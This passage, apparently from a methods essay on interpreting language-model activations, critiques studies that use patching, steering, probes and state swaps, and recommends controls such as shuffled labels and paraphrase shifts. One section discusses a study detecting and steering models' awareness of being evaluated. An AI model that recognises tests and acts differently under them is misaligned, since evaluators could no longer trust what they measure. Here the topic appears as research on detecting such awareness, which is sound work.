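Their other evidence comes from activation patching. They made 200 pairs of texts, one from the grid and one from the ring, that ended in the same word. They then ran the ring text with its last state replaced by the one from the grid text. A score of 0 means the model's predictions favoured ring neighbours as much as without the replacement, and 1 means they favoured grid neighbours as much as after the grid text. The score was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30. The last score is almost guaranteed, because a state that close to the output nearly determines the prediction by itself.

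To rule out copying, they looked separately at grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the final word in the ring text. Patching favoured these neighbours too from layer 26 onwards. But the patched state came from the grid text, where a 1,400-token walk would almost certainly have included those pairs, so it could carry neighbours that the model had already copied. A fair test would have to leave the pairs out of both texts.

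They also subtracted the average state after ring texts from the average after grid texts and added five times this difference to the states of new ring texts. This moved the model 45% of the way towards the grid preference. A random vector of the same length moved it 2%, and a vector computed after shuffling the "grid" and "ring" labels moved it about −1%. The random vector shows that not every change of that size has this effect, and the shuffled labels show that the effect depends on which texts came from which structure. The shuffled control may be a weaker test than it looks, because averages over shuffled groups are nearly equal, so their difference will be short unless the researcher rescales it.

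Neither control removes a difference in word frequency. The four inner words make up a third of a long grid walk but only a quarter of a ring walk, so the added vector may work partly by making those words more likely. Kowalyshyn and colleagues found that this vector was much less able to promote neighbours missing from the text. They interpret the incomplete effect as a sign that copying also matters.

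### Representations that models struggle to use

A map should be useful for more than predicting the next step. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation inert in a given situation if it is present but has no causal effect on the response. They tested four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters.

One experiment put the walk either at the start of the model's own reply, where the model only had to continue it, or in the user's message. The models continued it reliably but did poorly when it was in the user's message, although the geometry was about equally good in both cases. An induction circuit would explain this well. It looks up the current token, and when the walk is in the user's message, other text comes between the walk and the answer, so the current token is no longer the last word of the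 walk.

In another experiment, the prompt contained the walk followed by examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two places below it on the grid. The model then had to apply the rule to a new word. On the 4 × 4 grid, accuracy was about 40% at best. For a rule that moves only one place, guessing a random neighbour would score 33%. When the prompt included each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%, so the rule itself wasn't the main difficulty. The words' states also matched the grid less well in the examples than in the walk.

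Lepori and colleagues gave the same task to Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 models, which can reason in writing before they answer. The models did better when the words were arranged in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. If a model succeeded by reasoning in writing, that would be little evidence about the geometry of its hidden states, because it could write out the grid and read it back.

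### What the exchange settles

One round of mixing can turn random vectors into a plot that looks like a grid, so such a plot is not evidence that a model has inferred a grid. It is fairly clear that next-word prediction depends mostly on copying heads, at least in Llama-3.1-8B. The claim that the model first builds a map and then uses it to make predictions has lost most of its support.

We don't yet know whether the model also infers some structure. The interventions by Ransome and by Kowalyshyn and colleagues show that the relevant directions affect predictions, but copying could explain both results. The failures that Lepori and colleagues found make a general-purpose map unlikely in the models they tested, but those models could still have a more limited representation that helps only while the walk continues.

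A better test would use a step that the model can't copy from the context. The researcher could write walks that never move between "plane" and "math", although the two words are neighbours on the grid, and check whether the model gives "math" more probability after "plane" than words farther away. The walks would have to be fairly short, because in a long walk the step's absence is good evidence that it isn't allowed, and a model that had inferred the rest of the grid might correctly leave it out. The test should rely on the model's predictions rather than the geometry, because the same mixing rule, applied to random vectors with that connection missing, would also bring the two words closer together through the neighbours they share.

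## Checking that the shift carries the claimed content and affects outputs

Suppose the shift in the expert and beginner study exceeds the paraphrase baseline, holds for new wordings and questions, and doesn't appear in a model with random layers. The researcher still can't conclude that the model represents the user's knowledge and adapts its answers to it. That conclusion combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

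| Claim | Evidence | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Movement: the context moved the state | a shift larger than irrelevant changes cause | paraphrases, neutral text of equal length |
| Content: the state moved along a direction that carries the named information | the direction sorts new wordings, questions and formats correctly | random directions, directions from shuffled labels or other contrasts |
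| Use: the movement changes what the model does | replacing or adding activations changes the output | random vectors of equal length, shifts from control prompts |

Published studies often show movement and then describe it as content or use.

### Drift that follows prompt length

In *Shadows in the Attention*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) claimed causal evidence that drift in a model's internal state leads it to state falsehoods. They gave six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and added more text to each prompt over 15 rounds. In one series the added text was relevant but contained subtle errors, and in the other it was irrelevant. The measured rate of false answers rose, as did several measures of how far the hidden states and attention had moved from their values for the question alone.

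The study didn't intervene on the states, so its evidence is only correlational, and its prompts also grew longer every round. It used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare how a model spreads its attention over positions in two prompts. The divergence levelled off near 0.69 in all six models, which the paper interprets as attention locking into place. But the maximum possible value is ln 2, or about 0.693, and a difference in length alone pushes the divergence towards that maximum. If attention were perfectly even, comparing a 20-token prompt with a 400-token one would give 0.59, and comparing it with a 4,000-token one would give 0.68.

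Their rank correlation of attention has the same problem. In every round listed, the values for two models from the same family differed by at most 0.0001, although one model in each pair was several times larger. Models in a family usually split text into the same tokens, so the measure probably reflects the number of tokens and little else. The distance between hidden states didn't rise consistently. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it fell from 0.155 to 0.115 with relevant text and from 0.139 to 0.067 with irrelevant text.

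The output scores are also doubtful. From round 7 onwards, all six models had exactly the same average similarity to the reference answers (0.8228 with relevant text and 0.8119 with irrelevant text). Six models are very unlikely to write answers that score identically, so the scored text may have included the added context. The study supports at most the claim that the representations shifted. To attribute that shift to the content of the added text, it would need a comparison with neutral text of the same length in every round.

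### Retrieved documents and refusals

Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, used better controls. They tested three models on each question with a relevant document, a distracting document on a similar topic, a random document retrieved for another question, and no document. They compared the last token's final-layer states across these conditions. The random documents often moved the state furthest, which comparing only relevant documents with no document would not have shown.

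The shift coincided with refusals. On trivia questions that Gemma3-27B could answer without help, a random document made the model decline to answer 97.6% of the time. The base version of the model, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions, declined only 3.8% of the time, and its states barely differed between document types.

The last token's final state nearly determines the first word of the answer, so it will differ between a refusal and a name, whatever caused the refusal. This difference alone therefore doesn't show that models recognise useless documents and switch to refusing, as Yeh and Li conclude. Their layer-by-layer results are harder to explain by the upcoming refusal. In Llama4-17B, prompts with random documents were already separate from those with relevant documents by layer 23, while prompts with distracting documents, which are also useless, overlapped with the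 relevant ones until much later. The early layers may therefore separate documents by how closely they resemble the question rather than by whether they help answer it.

Relevant documents moved the states only slightly, even for questions the model had got wrong without a document. But Gemma3-27B answered 65.2% of these questions correctly when given a relevant document, so a small shift accompanied a large change in behaviour. Yeh and Li instead take the small shift as a sign that the documents had too little influence.

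This is good evidence that the states move and that the movement is linked to behaviour, but it doesn't establish that the shift carries the claimed content or affects the output. The most useful check would be to compare these refusals with refusals that have another cause, such as an instruction to decline. If the states move to the same place in both cases, the drift reflects the refusal rather than a judgement about the document.

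### Testing a direction on new material

To test whether the direction $u$ carries the user's level of knowledge, the researcher in the expert and beginner study can estimate it from six wording pairs, written as sentences, and 20 of the questions. The other four pairs, written as profile fields, and the other 20 questions form the test set. If $u$ does carry this content, expert states should lie further along it than beginner states for the same question. The test set should also include a sentence that uses the word "expert" without describing the user as one, such as "The user's neighbour is an expert in this subject". A direction that tracks only the word would group this sentence with the expert prompts.

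A random direction is the simplest control to run, but it is also the easiest to beat because, in 4,096 dimensions, it captures very little of any shift. A direction that responds to prompt length or to the word "expert" would beat it too.

Shuffled labels are a stricter control because they produce a direction from the same states by the same method. Swapping "expert" and "beginner" in three of the six training pairs cancels the shift that all six share and leaves only the differences between pairs. If directions built this way often sort the test prompts much better or worse than chance, a high score for $u$ is weaker evidence. For a p-value, the researcher should use all 64 patterns of swaps, not just those that swap exactly three pairs.

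Neither control shows what information $u$ carries. To investigate this, the researcher can compute directions from other contrasts, such as long and short prompts or formal and informal ones. If the formality direction classifies the test set as well as $u$ does, there is no good reason to call $u$ an expertise direction.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* includes the first of these controls. Its direction, built from 16 matched pairs, separated ordinary chats from prompts in an honesty benchmark called MASK, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in all six models. Random directions averaged about 0.5 at every layer. The comparison slightly favours the real direction, because only that direction was scored at its best layer. It also doesn't control for the differences in format and topic mentioned earlier.

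In one model, Nemotron3-49B, the direction's sign depended on the benchmark. When the researchers averaged over all prompt tokens, the AUROC on MASK was about 0.3 in the middle layers, so the rule they had calibrated on two other benchmarks had the wrong sign for MASK. A test on a single new dataset would not have revealed this.

### Truth vectors and their labels

In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) studied how added context changes a model's representation of truth. For each statement, they told the model to support or refute it, with and without relevant context. They subtracted the last-token state for the false completion from the state for the true one and called the difference a truth vector. They measured the angle between the truth vectors with and without context, and the ratio of their squared lengths. In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters,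 the two vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and closer in direction in middle ones.

The study controls thoroughly for irrelevant context. It uses random characters, random words, grammatical nonsense and Wikipedia paragraphs, all with the same number of words as the real context, as well as real contexts from other statements. In the final layer of the two larger models, relevant context changed the angle significantly more than the control did in 51 of 80 comparisons, compared with only 11 of 80 in the two smaller models.

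Adarsh and colleagues conclude that relevant context generally has the greater effect, but they count a comparison as a success if either the angle or the length ratio is significantly larger. This rule raises the number of successes from 62 to 143 of 160 and hides results in the opposite direction. For geographical claims in Qwen3-4B, relevant context changed the angle by 12.8 degrees less than mismatched context did, but the comparison still counts as a success because of the length ratio.

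A more basic problem is that neither measure depends on which completion is true. If $v$ is the truth vector without context and $v'$ the one with context, the angle comes from

$$\cos\theta = \frac{v^{\top}v'}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert v'\rVert}.$$

Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement changes $v$ to $-v$ and $v'$ to $-v'$, which leaves their lengths and the angle between them unchanged. Shuffling the truth labels across statements would therefore reproduce every angle and length ratio exactly. The study actually measures how context changes the difference between being told to support a statement and being told to refute it.

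Separate probes could classify statements as true or false, usually best in the middle layers, so the states contain information about truth, but the angles don't show what happens to that information. To test whether the pattern is related to truth, one could repeat the analysis with two instructions unrelated to truth, such as to reply formally or informally. The evidence that the shift affects outputs is also weak, because the angle correlated only weakly with changes in output probabilities, and Adarsh and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational.

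### When a direction changes its meaning

A direction that passes every test in one context may represent something else in another. If the true direction for distinguishing experts from beginners rotates by 60 degrees in a new context, the old direction captures only half of the separation, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. A researcher who saw the measured separation halve couldn't tell whether the model distinguished the two groups less clearly or made the same distinction along a different direction.

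In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, each followed by "Yes" or "No", and trained a probe on the answer token's state to recognise factual answers. They then told the model it was opposite day and showed it a few reversed answers, after which the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones. The probe may have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so they retrained it with opposite-day examples included.

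The retrained probe still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it made claims about chakras and eventually called itself a god. Lampinen and colleagues measured the probe's score for the true answer minus its score for the false one. A shift that changes both scores equally cancels out, so it can't explain the reversal.

General science questions were a useful control. Their scores stayed roughly the same through both conversations, and the model still answered 95% of them correctly, compared with 99% without any conversation. On questions about chakras, its accuracy fell from 77.8% to zero. The stable science scores are slightly weaker evidence than they seem, because Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer partly by how well the probe handled general questions after these conversations. But the ordering was the same in the other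 layers where the probe worked.

A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun was another good control. It hardly changed the scores, so a long text on a strange subject isn't enough to reverse them. When the model played both sides of an argument about its own consciousness, the scores switched back and forth with the speaker.

The model may now represent false claims about chakras as true. Alternatively, the direction may represent what the current speaker would assert, which normally coincides with the truth. The switching in the argument favours the second interpretation, and Lampinen and colleagues also think role-play fits the results better than a change in the model's beliefs. The study therefore shows clearly that the representations shift, but what the shift represents is uncertain. Lampinen and colleagues report no directions fitted to shuffled labels, which would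 show how often an arbitrary direction fitted to the same states also reverses.

In the expert and beginner study, a researcher who wants to apply $u$ after a long conversation can first test it there on sentences whose meaning the conversation doesn't affect. If it fails, the researcher can estimate a new direction from some of those sentences and test both directions on the rest. If only the new direction works, the model still represents the information, but along a different direction. If the old direction works on these sentences but reverses on others, as it did for Lampinen and colleagues, the researcher needs to reconsider its name.

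### Replacing or adding activations

Testing whether the model uses the shift requires an intervention. The researcher can run a question with a beginner prompt and replace the last token's state at one layer with the state from an expert prompt, or add the average expert shift to the beginner state (steering). The researcher might then measure how much more probable a technical answer becomes relative to a plain one.

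A random vector of equal length shows whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. This control is easy to beat, because most of a random vector may lie in directions that barely affect later layers. If those layers respond to only 100 of 4,096 directions, a random vector of length 10 has a component of only about 1.6 in them.

Shifts from control prompts are a stricter comparison than random vectors. The researcher can take the shift between two beginner wordings, or the shift from irrelevant text, and rescale it to the length of the expert shift. Suppose the expert shift raises the log-odds of a technical answer by 1.2, a paraphrase shift raises them by 0.9 and a random vector by 0.1. The expert shift's effect is then 1.1 larger than the random vector's but only 0.3 larger than the paraphrase shift's. When the researcher replaces whole states, the equivalent control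 is a state from another beginner wording.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* shows how a direction can carry the claimed content with little sign that it affects outputs. The researchers collected three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and another model rated how clearly each answer showed awareness of being tested. A prompt's position along the direction barely predicted this rating. The strongest correlation in each model was below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was below the random-direction baseline. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no such awareness, so the ratings had little variation to predict.

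But steering along the same direction raised the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 3, by about 0.2 to 1.5 points in three models. The random-direction control covers the classification and the correlation, but not the steering. Steering in the opposite direction partly substitutes for the missing control, because that vector has the same length and had smaller effects.

At full strength, the added vector was about as long as the model's average activation. The difference between the activations for two ordinary prompts is probably much shorter, so the steered states may be unlike any that a prompt would produce. A test of how the model behaves in normal use should add a vector no longer than the shift the context causes.

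### Swapping the states of two framings

*StateSwap* avoids giving states unnatural lengths by exchanging real ones. It asked Qwen-2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B the same multiple-choice questions twice, once for the correct option and once for the incorrect ones. Each prompt ended in a token the models had never seen in training. The states at this token differed between the two framings, mainly in the intermediate layers, and far more than they did with shuffled labels. *StateSwap* then replaced this token's states in a range of layers with those from the other framing. The table shows accuracy before and after the swap.

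| Model and test | Asked for the correct option | Asked for the incorrect options |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU subset | 65.5% → 66.5% | 65.4% → 66.3% |
| Qwen, Chinese medical exam | 77.1% → 80.3% | 74.4% → 77.5% |
| GLM, MMLU subset | 66.5% → 69.2% | 68.7% → 72.4% |
| GLM, Chinese medical exam | 75.9% → 76.8% | 73.5% → 77.9% |

Every score after the swap was higher than both pre-swap scores in its row. If the swap simply transferred one framing's answers to the other, the better framing in each row should have scored lower. The scoring method may explain part of the increase. Each score combines two versions of the prompt by strict majority and counts ties as wrong, so a question counts as correct only if the answers to both versions are correct. The swap could raise the score just by making those answers agree more often.

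The swapped states clearly affect the output, but the framing they carry may not be the cause. Replacing the states with zeros or random values disrupted the answers much more than the swap did, which shows that the answers depend on the token having a plausible state. A stricter comparison would take the replacement from a reworded prompt with the same framing. The study already has two versions of each prompt, so this would be easy to add.

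The models also may not normally use such a state. In prompts without the new token, swapping the last ordinary token's states left the answers almost unchanged. The new token may have given the information a route that ordinary prompts don't have.

### Why a successful intervention can mislead

Intervening along a direction can change the output even if the model never uses that direction in normal processing. Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first depends on the context, but later layers ignore it. The second affects the answer, but it is zero in both contexts. The state is (0, 0) in the beginner context and (2, 0) in the expert context, so the context has no effect on the answer.

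Now suppose the researcher tests the diagonal direction, which weights both coordinates equally. The expert state lies further along it than the beginner state, so the direction passes the content test. Moving the beginner state along the diagonal until it is as far along as the expert state gives (1, 1). This changes the second coordinate and therefore the answer, so the direction seems to pass the test of use. Removing the diagonal component from the expert state gives (1, −1), which also changes the answer.

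Replacing the whole state with (2, 0) exposes the mistake, because the second coordinate stays at zero and the answer doesn't change. A difference of averages would also point along the first coordinate and have no effect here. The risk of this mistake is greater when the researcher searches for the direction with the largest effect on the output. Lampinen and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Makelov and colleagues that describes this kind of illusion.

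An intervention can also work for a reason other than the one claimed. In the word-grid task, moving a state may change only which word's neighbours the model copies. An intervention's effect may also differ in another context. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction, read just before the answer, that made the model more likely to say "yes" to questions about chakras when added. After the chakra conversation, adding it made the model more likely to say "no". For questions about consciousness, the effect was similar before and after the conversation.

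The researcher in the expert and beginner study should therefore first replace whole states in the beginner prompts with states from the expert prompts, at a layer well before the output. If the answers become more technical, and states from other beginner wordings don't have this effect, the next step is to replace only the component along $u$. Comparing the two effects shows how much of the change $u$ can produce. Giving the expert prompts the beginner value along $u$ should then make their answers plainer. If it doesn't, $u$ can change the answers but probably isn't necessary for the model to adapt to an expert.
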